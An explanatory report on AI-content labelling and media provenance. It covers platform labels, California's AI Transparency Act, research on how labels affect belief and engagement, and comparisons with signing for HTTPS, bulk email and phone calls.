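A platform pays to read, store and display provenance data, but much of the benefit goes to viewers and to people a fake might have harmed. Labels may also reduce activity on the platform. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) suggests that users may be less likely to re-share a labelled post and that mistaken labels could annoy creators.

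Google, Meta and TikTok also provide AI tools, so they are labelling work made with their own products. Tubefilter (2026), a trade publication about online video, doubted that TikTok's efforts to teach users about AI would achieve much while the app kept making AI videos easy and profitable to post. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, thought the first audit showed that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

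Platforms do have some reasons to identify AI content. TikTok has tested a setting that lets people see less of it, which works only if TikTok knows which videos are AI-generated. X's head of brand safety presented its new labels at an industry event in New York, presumably because advertisers don't want to appear next to fakes. But TikTok can adjust a feed and X can reassure advertisers without passing the provenance record on to anyone, which fits Parsons's remark that platforms sometimes use C2PA data internally.

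The latest changes rely mostly on automatic detection and creators' declarations. *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026) reports that YouTube made its labels more prominent in 2026 and began to label some photorealistic AI content automatically when creators hadn't disclosed it. YouTube started labelling AI-generated music in October (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*). X's experimental labels describe how a post used AI and why X flagged it, so that creators have something specific to dispute.

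Instagram already required users to label AI content, but many didn't. On 2 December 2026, it announced that it would stop recommending users who fail to label realistic AI images and videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Instagram admitted that its systems "may not always get this right" and said creators could ask for a review.

Unlike signed provenance, detection can catch AI content that has no record. But detectors sometimes wrongly flag real photos as AI, and if a platform stops recommending a photographer's work because of such a mistake, the photographer has to appeal. A signed record from the camera would be useful evidence, but in March Instagram didn't seem to read C2PA manifests at all.

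### TikTok's three billion labels

TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated by 27 July 2026, when C2PA (2026) announced that the company had joined its steering committee, where it will help guide the standard's technical development. The previous November, TikTok had reported labelling 1.3 billion videos. If the two counts are comparable, it added about 1.7 billion labels in eight months, or roughly 7 million a day.

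TikTok's count of 3 billion labels doesn't show what share of its AI content is labelled, because the company hasn't published the total amount. Three billion labels would cover 75% of 4 billion items, but only 10% of 30 billion. The count could also rise while the share fell, if the total amount of AI content grew at a faster rate than the number of labels.

The figure also doesn't show how much Content Credentials contributed, because it combines them with invisible watermarks and labels that creators added themselves. Some of the labeled content may not be AI-generated.

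Indicator's audits have the opposite weakness. The author made every file in the March test, so the total is known, but the sample was small and came from three companies' tools. The two sets of figures are compatible, because a platform that labels a third of its AI content can still apply billions of labels. TikTok could use its own records to count how many of the uploads that arrive with a valid manifest declaring AI get a label viewers can see.

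### California's duties for large platforms

From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to look for provenance data, show it and avoid removing it. The state's AI Transparency Act began in 2024 as a law about AI generators, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added duties for platforms and device makers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the overall plan as labelling all AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and displaying both labels online.

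The governor signed two further amendments on 30 September 2026, so earlier summaries, such as The National Law Review's *California's Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026), are partly out of date. One amendment, AB 2713, rewrote the platform duties before they took effect.

The duties apply to social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a platform must:

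- detect whether content has provenance data;
- show users clearly whether the data identifies the content as captured by a device, or as generated or substantially altered by AI, and name the device or AI system;
- let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link to another site, or by downloading it;
- not knowingly strip the data or a digital signature from content that people upload or download, as far as this is technically feasible.

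AB 853 allowed a platform to meet the inspection duty by letting users download content with its provenance record attached. Copyright owners privately complained to the bill's author that this would encourage piracy. Under AB 2713, the platform can instead offer the record alone, in a format that people can't easily attach to other content.

The Act covers data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. It doesn't name C2PA or IPTC, but both organisations' formats seem to qualify. If they do, Instagram will have to read C2PA manifests and LinkedIn will have to read the IPTC field. YouTube would also have trouble arguing that a notice like the one the Post found is clear and conspicuous, because viewers have to open the video's description to see it.

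Lawmakers addressed the privacy objection by protecting only "system provenance data". This is information about the type of device or service, or about authenticity, that nobody could reasonably link to a particular user. Platforms don't have to keep or display personal information, so they can still delete the coordinates of a user's home. The distinction is sensible, but it creates work for engineers, because a platform that removes the photographer's name from a manifest has to sign a new one.

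Platforms may also argue over the words "knowingly" and "technically feasible". A company might say that its old image software drops manifests automatically, but after several published tests it could hardly say that it didn't know this was happening. The text doesn't explicitly require a record to validate after the platform resizes a picture. A platform might keep a manifest whose hash no longer matches, which would help an investigator but might worry an ordinary user who sees a failed check.

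The duties apply only where there is provenance data. If a forger removes the record before uploading a video, this part of the Act doesn't require the platform to recognise the video as AI-generated. AB 2713 also includes data "otherwise associated with" content, which might cover a manifest that a platform could recover through a watermark, but nobody has yet tested that phrase in court.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of a breach counts as a separate violation. A breach that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is small for a company like Meta or Google. The total could be enormous if a court treated every stripped file as a separate violation, but the text doesn't make clear whether it should. Only the state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, so a photographer whose provenance data is stripped can't bring a case under the Act.

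### More marked files from generators and cameras

Platforms can label files automatically only if somebody has marked them first. TikTok said in 2024 that its automatic labels might increase slowly at first for this reason. The other September amendment, SB 1000, should increase the number of marked files. It extends the Act's marking duty from AI generators with more than a million monthly users to almost every generator that the public can use in California (bill text in CalMatters, 2026).

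The company behind a generator must, as far as technically feasible, include a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the generator creates or alters. The disclosure gives the company's name, the system's name and version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also follow industry standards and be extremely difficult to remove. SB 1000 dropped an earlier requirement to also offer users a visible label. From 2027, websites may not knowingly offer downloads of AI models that leave out the disclosure.

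Under AB 853, cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 must record the maker's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. They must do this by default and give users a choice about it. Older devices don't need an update, so the effect will be gradual.

The rule for devices may also require less than its supporters hope. It has no explicit signature requirement, and ordinary Exif metadata can already hold the maker, the model and the date. A manufacturer might argue that it complies by continuing to write these fields, which anyone can edit. They would be a poor way to label real content "real", which is how the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarizes the plan. The committee also notes that SB 1000 removes the definition of "latent", a word the device rule still uses, which adds to the uncertainty.

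Apple's Reference Image also fits the duty poorly, because it is optional and proprietary, while the Act requires a record by default and refers to widely adopted specifications. Apple would therefore need to add something simpler to ordinary photographs, and an unsigned field might be easiest.

### Possible challenges from courts and Congress

Courts have blocked two California laws on election deepfakes, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. One required large platforms to remove or label certain content before elections, and the other banned people from distributing some deceptive election material. The Transparency Act doesn't appear to have faced a lawsuit. It may be easier to defend, because it requires platforms to pass on information already attached to a file without making them judge whether the content is deceptive. A company could still object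 that the state is forcing it to publish something.

Congress could also override the Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal framework that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed in June 2026. The draft would suspend state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The issue was still in dispute in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on EPIC, which has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025.

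California's plan requires companies that build generators to mark AI content, and requires social networks and search engines to display provenance records. A law limited to AI development might affect the first duty more than the second. Depending on its final wording, platforms might still have to show records that AI companies no longer have to attach.

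## How viewers read provenance labels, and how labels can mislead

A provenance record can fill several screens, but a platform has to reduce it to a few words under a post. Those words can mislead people even when the record is accurate. In 2024, for example, Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on real photographs.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta began using the label in May 2024, relying partly on metadata that editing programs write into files. This metadata can record even minor edits made with AI tools. Meta explained in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* that such edits triggered the label, which surprised many creators.

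Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on a real picture of a team winning a cricket tournament, an example that Today in Digital Marketing's *Meta Thinks Everything Is AI Now* took from TechCrunch. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on a basketball picture he had shot on film 40 years earlier. According to APH Networks' *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'*, he suspected that using Adobe's cropping tool and flattening the image had triggered it. In many of these cases the metadata may have been correct, because an AI tool had changed some pixels, but viewers would naturally read "Made with AI" as describing the whole picture.

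Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash* described photographers as "on the warpath". The label had exaggerated small edits, and Meta changed its wording to "AI info", which people could click for an explanation. In September 2024 it also moved the label for AI-edited pictures into the post's menu, while pictures it detected as fully AI-generated kept a visible label. Data Phoenix objected that this treated very different edits alike. Whether someone used AI to extend the background of a real photo or to add people who were never there, the label would be in a menu that few viewers open.

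Instagram now has two labels: "AI info" for individual posts and "AI-generated profile" for accounts that feature an AI-generated person (Rodrigue, 2026, *Instagram AI disclosure policy*). The rules Meta announced on 2 December 2026 also cover Facebook (Bell, 2026, *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*) and apply to images, video and audio that people could mistake for real. Meta will first limit the reach of an unlabelled post and notify its creator, who can add the label or ask for a review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Accounts that repeatedly post unlabelled AI content will no longer be recommended to new people.

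Cartoons and minor edits such as cropping or brightening are exempt, which answers the main complaint of 2024 as long as Meta's systems can recognise a minor edit. In September 2026, gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) reported that photographs were still getting the AI label after people removed the background with Canva, while some AI-generated pictures got none. A mistaken label could embarrass a photographer in 2024, and under the new rules it could also keep a picture out of recommendations until somebody reviews it.

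In March 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, found that the "AI info" label on video depended on users disclosing AI or on somebody referring the video to Meta's policy team. *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* describes this as inadequate for the amount of AI content that circulates during a war. Some members wanted Meta to label the most deceptive AI posts and also stop recommending them. The December rules limit the reach of unlabelled AI content, but a deceptive video keeps its reach if its creator labels it.

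### Making a real picture look fake

Souza's label was presumably an accident, but someone could produce the same result deliberately. Young and colleagues call this a "reversal attack", which makes authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. In one of their examples, an attacker uses an AI tool to make an insignificant change to a genuine photograph, and the tool signs a record correctly stating that AI modified part of the picture. If a website then tells viewers only that the picture is "AI-generated or modified", they may dismiss all of it.

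This attack is hard to defend against because every statement in the record is true. A government that wanted to discredit a photograph of police violence could cite a valid signature as evidence. The opposite attack, in which a record describes an AI picture as a camera capture, requires a false statement, so better camera security and quick revocation can help.

Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show where in the picture an edit was made and, when possible, a thumbnail of the original, so people can judge whether the change matters. They would show the public only high-confidence results, while investigators could also have access to weaker ones. They want C2PA to promote research-based standards for displaying provenance consistently, because platforms currently do it in very different ways. They also say that regulators who require a visible mark should support a single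 standard one.

Showing only high-confidence results would not stop the attack on a genuine photograph, because the altered copy has a valid manifest and a matching hash. The defence depends on the extra detail, and few people look for it. Michael Wessel of Copenhagen Business School told Sørensen in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article on the school's website, that by Meta's own figures only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. Meta's labels have been discreet, so clearer ones might do better, but probably only a small minority of viewers will see a thumbnail that they have to click to open.

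A platform could put more of the detail in the label itself, such as "background edited with AI". It would still have to decide which edits to mention, and the size of an edit is a poor guide. Removing a weapon from someone's hand may change fewer pixels than replacing a dull sky. Young and colleagues acknowledge that touch-ups are hard to separate from edits that change a picture's meaning, and add that some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising.

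### What people take a label to mean

Small changes in a label's wording can lead viewers to read it as an accusation of deception instead of a description of how an image was made. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, reviews earlier work in which people correctly associated "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them.

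But the wording of the label made almost no difference in an experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, 2026). In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve invented posts, mostly about politics. Six contained real news photographs and six AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. One group saw no labels. For the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, carried a label that read either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated how likely it was that each event had really happened.

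The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the pictured event by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.093. Both reductions are a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that people treat either label as a general warning. They compare their result with an American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, in which "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. Wording seemed to matter there, although that experiment's stronger label was "Manipulated" rather than "Misleading". The German participants had an average age of 31 and most had a degree, so older or less educated users might react differently.

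A general warning is useful if AI pictures mostly show things that never happened, as they did in the German experiment. It causes problems when a true post uses an AI picture or a false post uses a human-made one. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment that included both cases. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended. But they also made people more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images and more receptive to false claims with human-made images. Labelling could therefore make people less likely to believe an accurate flood warning with an AI illustration, and more likely to believe a false one with an old photograph of a real flood.

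The same confusion occurs with text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the online volunteers in most of these studies. Half saw an article labelled as AI-generated, and half saw it without the label. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy, but its broader effects were limited. The paper also reviews experiments in which AI labels had no significant effect on perceived credibility or quality, so the size of the effect is far from settled.

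### Whether unlabelled pictures gain trust they don't deserve

Google cited the "implied truth effect", in which labelling some content makes unlabelled content seem more credible, when it decided to sign ordinary Pixel photographs as well as AI edits. The best-known evidence for it comes from studies of fact-checking labels on headlines. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it with AI pictures by comparing how people rated unlabelled pictures when other posts had labels and when none did.

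Exposure to labels raised belief in the unlabelled pictures by 0.019 on the same scale, or 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). This is about a fifth of a label's direct effect, compared with the ratio of about a third that Pennycook and colleagues had found for fact-checked headlines. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that explaining the labelling policy doesn't remove the effect, so a help page about incomplete labels is unlikely to solve the problem.

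Some of the extra trust was deserved, because most of the unlabelled pictures were real. Belief in real photographs rose by 0.024. Belief in unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, which was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to establish whether the two increases differ. Labels may therefore have helped people recognise real photographs at least as much as they increased belief in unlabelled AI pictures.

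These figures give a rough idea of what share of its fakes a platform has to label to do more good than harm. Suppose each labelled fake loses 0.091 points of belief and each unlabelled fake gains 0.019. If the platform labels a share *p* of its fakes, average belief in them falls only when 0.091*p* is larger than 0.019(1 − *p*), so *p* has to exceed about 17%. If unlabelled fakes gain only 0.011, the smaller estimate for AI pictures, the threshold is about 11%. Instagram labelled 14% of the AI images in Indicator's March 2026 audit, which is between the two thresholds.

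The calculation probably overstates the harm of sparse labelling. A quarter of the posts in the treated groups had labels, and people who see labels only occasionally may infer less from a missing one. But the calculation also counts all fakes equally. People who want to deceive others will avoid labels if they can, so the unlabelled fakes are likely to include the most harmful ones, and even a small increase in belief in those could matter.

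### What a label costs in likes and shares

In a Copenhagen Business School study, *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) ran two online experiments with 325 and 371 participants. They showed people Instagram profiles with pictures labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Both AI labels reduced people's emotional response and their willingness to like, share or otherwise interact, even though the content was the same.

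The effect was largest for emotional posts, which are meant to create a personal connection, such as an influencer's sunset post. Sørensen reports that emotional engagement with these was about 46 percentage points lower when the label was "AI-generated" and 24 points lower when it was "AI-enhanced". For informative posts, such as a product announcement, the drops were about 27 and 13 points. Disclosing AI enhancement only after people had seen an emotional post reduced the drop by about 13 points, but the delay made no difference for fully AI-generated content.

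These numbers probably overstate how much an AI label would hurt a post on a real feed. The comparison posts had a "human-created" label, which may have made them more attractive than an ordinary post with no label. Participants also had good reason to notice the labels, whereas Wessel says many platforms deliberately make theirs easy to overlook. AI Forensics found that creators' disclosures on TikTok were often buried in long lists of hashtags.

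Carney, Riveros and Tully, in *Made with AI* (2025), analysed engagement on TikTok after it introduced its disclosure policy, and ran a series of preregistered experiments. The TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. In that data, disclosure was associated with lower engagement. Creators who disclose AI use may differ from those who don't, so the TikTok data alone can't prove that labels caused the drop, but the experiments support that explanation.

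Carney and colleagues found that the loss came from people feeling less of a personal bond with the creator, not from worries about quality or a general dislike of AI. The bond was weaker partly because people assumed that the creator had made less effort, and disclosures that signalled more effort reduced the loss. These findings are consistent with the Copenhagen result that people mind AI less when it is a tool than when it is the author. They also suggest that "AI info" is a poor label for creators too, because it doesn't mention what the person did.

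Two studies found no clear drop in engagement from AI labels or from adding detail to them. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* describes an experiment with 911 people, presented at the CHI conference in 2025, in which labels helped people identify AI content without significantly changing how likely they were to like, comment or share. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) tested three levels of detail on 105 people. More detailed labels seemed more transparent and didn't affect engagement, though a study this small could easily miss a small drop.

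Disclosing the use of AI can sometimes help. Lau, in *This Video Was Made by AI*, describes a Chinese experiment in which Chen, Wang and Hao showed 479 people a screenshot of a TikTok product video, with or without a headline saying that AI had made it. People who saw the headline rated the quality lower but were more willing to engage, perhaps because AI videos were still a novelty. Familiarity with AI characters may also help. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a large field experiment in which the negative effects of disclosure reversed among people who had interacted with virtual influencers before.

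The type of content may explain much of the disagreement. People expect a travel influencer to be a person, but they watch a product video mainly to see the product. The mix of content around a post also matters. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (summarised in the EEG paper), people read identical Airbnb profiles, and attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only if readers believed that some profiles were written by humans and others by AI. Most social media feeds are now mixed, so an AI label is likely to reduce trust in the creator somewhat.

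### Why an honest creator might avoid a label

Even honest disclosure can reduce trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not they had already suspected it. Creators therefore can't count on credit for being candid, even if they think viewers have already guessed.

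Penalties for concealment can make disclosure the better choice if detection is good enough. Suppose a label reduces a creator's engagement by 10%, and losing recommendations reduces it by 50%. Labelling then gives the creator more engagement on average only if the platform catches more than 20% of unlabelled posts, since 0.2 × 50% = 10%. The threshold for a first offence on Instagram is probably higher, because a creator who gets a notice can add the label and become eligible for recommendations again. A penalty on the whole account is more serious, but it only threatens people who repeatedly leave out labels and whose posts Meta detects.

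A photographer who uses AI to remove a speck of dust has a reason to choose editing software that doesn't record it, even with no wish to deceive anyone. If the software records the AI tool, a platform may exaggerate the edit, whereas a picture with no record will probably pass as an ordinary photograph. These studies measured how audiences reacted, not whether creators changed software, so we can't tell from them how common this is. The anger in 2024 suggests that photographers noticed which edits triggered the label.

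Meta's exemption for minor edits should weaken this incentive if its detection improves. Putting the label for edited pictures in a menu has a similar effect, because viewers see the picture before any mention of AI, which softened reactions to AI-enhanced posts in the Copenhagen experiments. Placing the label there also helps anyone who has used AI to change what a news photograph shows.

Photographers would have more reason to keep provenance records if the records got their pictures a favourable label. Instagram labels content "Captured with a camera" when it is verified as coming from one, even with minor edits, according to AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026). Fact-checking research offers some support for this approach. When Pennycook and colleagues added "Verified" labels to true headlines, the undeserved trust in unlabelled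 headlines disappeared, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that a "Human-made" label might do the same for pictures. But a positive label would also make forged camera records more valuable, and pictures from phones that can't sign them would look less trustworthy than before.

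## How signing spread on the web, in email and in telephone calls

Like camera makers and publishers, website owners, email senders and telephone companies have had to decide whether signing is worth the effort when few people may check the signatures. Secure web connections went from a minority of page loads to nearly all in about five years. Many bulk email senders began signing within months, once two large mail services required it. American telephone companies have been signing calls for about five years because of a federal law, but only a little over half of calls arrive with a signature.

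### The start-up problem

Signing is of little use until many people's software checks signatures, and software makers have little reason to add checks until many files are signed. Suppose that signing a picture costs a publisher 1 cent per reader and earns it 10 cents from each reader whose software checks the signature. Signing then pays only if more than 10% of readers have such software. Suppose also that software makers will add a check only when at least 20% of pictures are signed. If nobody signs or checks, neither side gains by going first, although both would be better off if everyone signed and checked. The camera makers and publishers that PetaPixel found waiting for each other were in roughly this position.

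There are several ways to solve this problem. Somebody can make signing cheaper, or give signers a benefit that doesn't depend on how many others take part. A company that checks signatures for a huge audience can start rejecting anything unsigned. A government can also require everyone to sign.

### Free certificates and stricter browsers

HTTPS is the secure version of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. The browser checks that the site's certificate matches its domain name and comes from an authority the browser trusts, then encrypts the traffic so that nobody in between can read or change it. Browsers supported HTTPS long before most sites used it, and a shop could use it to protect its customers' card numbers from eavesdroppers even if no other site had it. HTTPS therefore had an easier start than signed media, and its main obstacles were cost and effort.

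Getting and installing a certificate used to be "fairly expensive and a really annoying process", according to *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates*. Let's Encrypt, a certification authority that opened in December 2015, made certificates free by automating the work. A program on the website's server proves control of the domain, then collects and renews the certificate. ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, reports that the service grew from 492 million to 762 million websites in a year.

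*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, after which growth mostly stopped. Let's Encrypt's *10 years* uses Firefox data, in which the worldwide share rose from below 30% to about 80% in roughly five years and has stayed there. The US share is close to 95%. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, says it can't claim all the credit, which is fair, because browsers were also putting pressure on site owners during those years.

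Chrome pressured sites to adopt HTTPS mainly by showing a "Not secure" label beside the address of an HTTP page. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that this was the strongest warning a browser could give without disrupting people's browsing while HTTP was still common. But users often overlooked the label, and it appeared only after the connection had exposed their data.

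In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening an insecure connection to a public site. In 2015, that request would have interrupted more than half of page loads. When Google tried it on a small share of users in 2025, the median user saw less than one warning a week, partly because Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for sites people visit regularly. Thompson and colleagues say that high adoption of HTTPS made stronger measures possible. They also found that many of the organisations still using HTTP had not given switching any attention, though it wasn't especially hard.

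Chrome's new default exempts private addresses, such as the one for a home router's settings page, from its warning. Many networks use the same private address, so no authority can certify a single owner. The exemption spares people a warning about something they can't easily fix. A fair rule for pictures would likewise have to spare people whose cameras can't sign.

A browser maker can also change the rules for sites that already comply. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certification authorities' keys that use P-256, a common type of elliptic-curve cryptography. The change is part of Google's preparation for quantum computers. Affected sites have just over three months to get a new certificate, or their visitors will see a full-page warning.

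Public logs help keep certification authorities honest. Authorities record the certificates they issue in logs that anyone can search, and Chrome rejects public certificates without evidence of logging. A bank can therefore discover that an authority has issued a certificate for the bank's domain to a stranger. A similar log for cameras could expose an approved issuer that gave a stranger a certificate in Leica's name, but it wouldn't have exposed the forged Nikon pictures, because their certificate was genuine.

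As heise online points out, the padlock in a browser shows only that the connection to the server is secure, not that the website is honest. A fraudster can get a valid certificate for a domain that resembles a bank's. dechonet's *Let's Encrypt Changed the Internet (for Better and Worse)* argues that price used to discourage this, since few criminals would pay $150 for a fake PayPal page they planned to use for three days. Free certificates removed that obstacle for criminals as well as for honest site owners. If signing pictures becomes equally cheap, viewers should expect many valid records from signers they have no reason to trust.

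### Gmail and Yahoo's rules for bulk email

Email was designed without any check on the "From" line, so a sender could put any address there. Three standards now work together to verify it:

- SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The receiving service checks whether the message came from one of them.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to the message, which the receiving service checks with a public key that the domain publishes.
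- DMARC requires at least one of these checks to succeed for the domain in the "From" line. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject failed messages, treat them as suspicious or do nothing.

Using both SPF and DKIM helps authentication work when an email passes through other servers. A forwarded message usually fails SPF, because the forwarding server isn't on the original sender's list of approved servers, but the DKIM signature still works if the message is unchanged. A mailing list that adds a footer can break the signature, much as a social network does when it resizes a signed picture.

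DMARC dates from 2012, but voluntary adoption was slow. Red Sift's *Where are we now* (2024) reported that 91% of the world's domains had no DMARC record at the end of January 2024, though many of these presumably send little or no mail. Google and Yahoo had announced in October 2023 that companies sending more than 5,000 messages a day to their users would soon need a DMARC record. According to SiliconANGLE's *Research reveals a third of public companies aren’t prepared* (2024), 33% of listed companies weren't ready a month before the rule began. Bulk senders also had to use both SPF and DKIM, and EmailCloud's *Gmail and Yahoo Require Authentication for Bulk Senders* says those who didn't comply faced delivery failures and rejections.

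A month after the rules took effect in February 2024, Red Sift counted nearly 800,000 more DMARC records. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's finding that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024. If both figures cover the same period, about 140 billion still arrived. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* says that unauthenticated mail had already fallen by 75% after an earlier rule required some form of authentication for all messages to Gmail. Red Sift and Valimail sell email authentication, so they have an interest in describing the rules as a success, but the largest numbers come from Google.

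These rules worked because a few companies check mail for so many people, and a business whose newsletters bounce loses money immediately. The sender pays for the set-up, while Google and its users get less spam. Google and Yahoo were also fairly lenient at first. DMARC Creator's *DMARC Enforcement* notes that a bulk sender's DMARC record can ask receivers to take no action when a message fails, so a company could comply without risking its own badly configured mail.

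A spammer can register a domain and authenticate every message correctly, so Google and Yahoo also require bulk senders to keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Authentication makes that limit more useful, because a sender can't easily blame the complaints on someone else using its address.

### Why signed robocalls still get through

In the United States, telephone companies sign calls under a framework called STIR/SHAKEN, which is meant to stop callers from displaying numbers they have no right to use. Olivia Trusty, a commissioner at the national telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), says that the duty to sign comes from the TRACED Act of 2019 and that providers have been deploying the technology for roughly five years (Trusty, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*).

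The company that puts a call on the network signs the caller's number and states how much it knows about the caller. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor, Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a set of proposals from May, describes three levels of attestation. An "A" means the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A "B" means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right. A "C" usually means it has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad. The receiving company checks the signature and can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam.

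According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8% of calls arrived signed that month, the highest share the company has measured. TransNexus sells call-authentication software and collects the data from hundreds of telephone companies that use its products. The share hasn't risen steadily. The FCC cites the same firm's figures to show that it fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. The share was much higher for traffic between the top American providers, 84% of which was signed and verified in the first half of 2025, according to TNS (2025), which analyses calls for carriers.

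A call loses its signature when it passes through older equipment that doesn't use internet protocols, even if the companies at both ends support STIR/SHAKEN. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspects that some providers route calls through such equipment to hide that they signed them. Pictures similarly lose their manifests when they pass through an old image server.

Many of the signatures that do arrive are attached to false claims. TransNexus found that the ten providers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an "A" to 71% of the calls they signed in August 2026. The FCC had earlier found that Lingo Telecom put an "A" on 3,978 spoofed robocalls with an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. The signatures were cryptographically sound, like the one on Nikon's image of a flying pug, but Lingo had relied on its customer's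 assurance that the customer was entitled to the numbers.

Attestation levels still provide some information. In TransNexus' August data, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an "A" and 7.8% of those with a "C". A telephone company can use that difference in a spam filter, but it would be a mistake to tell customers that an "A" proves the caller is trustworthy.

Some false attestations have innocent explanations. A business may get its numbers from one company and place its calls through another, which has no direct way to verify the numbers. Similarly, when calls come through a reseller, the company that signs them may know only the reseller. But financial incentives also contribute. According to a filing quoted by the FCC, originating carriers earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". The company that vets a caller therefore loses revenue if it turns the caller away, while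 the person who answers the phone suffers the fraud.

Phone companies that sign calls falsely have faced little risk of losing the right to sign. The industry body that oversees STIR/SHAKEN told the FCC's staff that, on its own initiative, it had permanently withdrawn signing rights only from providers that failed to pay fees or supply revenue data. It has also acted after FCC enforcement, and some providers corrected their behaviour after complaints. As far as the FCC knows, the body has never suspended or removed a certification authority. This is a stronger warning for C2PA than the low share of signed calls, because the phone industry already has formal rules for revoking signing rights but has seldom applied them to false signatures.

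Phone companies normally still connect unsigned calls. The FCC's May proposals would require them to block unsigned calls that reach them over internet connections, except emergency and other public safety calls. Companies would not have to block calls from older networks, so the FCC asked whether bad actors would move to those networks. To discourage this, it proposed banning companies from deliberately choosing a route that drops signatures when one that keeps them is available. The FCC doesn't appear to have adopted these rules yet.

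The FCC can already cut off providers for other violations. In November 2026 it banned eight from American networks for ignoring requests to help trace illegal calls, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). Signatures help trace calls even when the "A" is false, because they identify the company that signed. Americans still receive about 140 million robocalls a day, based on YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026), although that count includes automated calls people want, such as appointment reminders.

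### How far the comparison holds for pictures

| System | Who checks | What happens without a valid signature | Who pays to sign | Whether the signature survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | The browser | Chrome warns before continuing | The site owner, often with a free certificate | Each connection gets a new check |
| Bulk email | The receiving mail service | The service may reject the message | The sender | Usually, unless somebody alters the message |
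| American phone calls | The receiving telephone company | The call normally rings | The company that originates the call | Not across older networks |
| Signed media | A few platforms, or a viewer with a checking tool | Usually nothing | The camera maker, publisher or photographer | Often not after an upload |

Signed media is most like telephone calls, because in both cases a signature has to survive passing through other companies' systems. HTTPS avoids this difficulty because a browser needs to check only its current connection and doesn't need a record of how the page was written.

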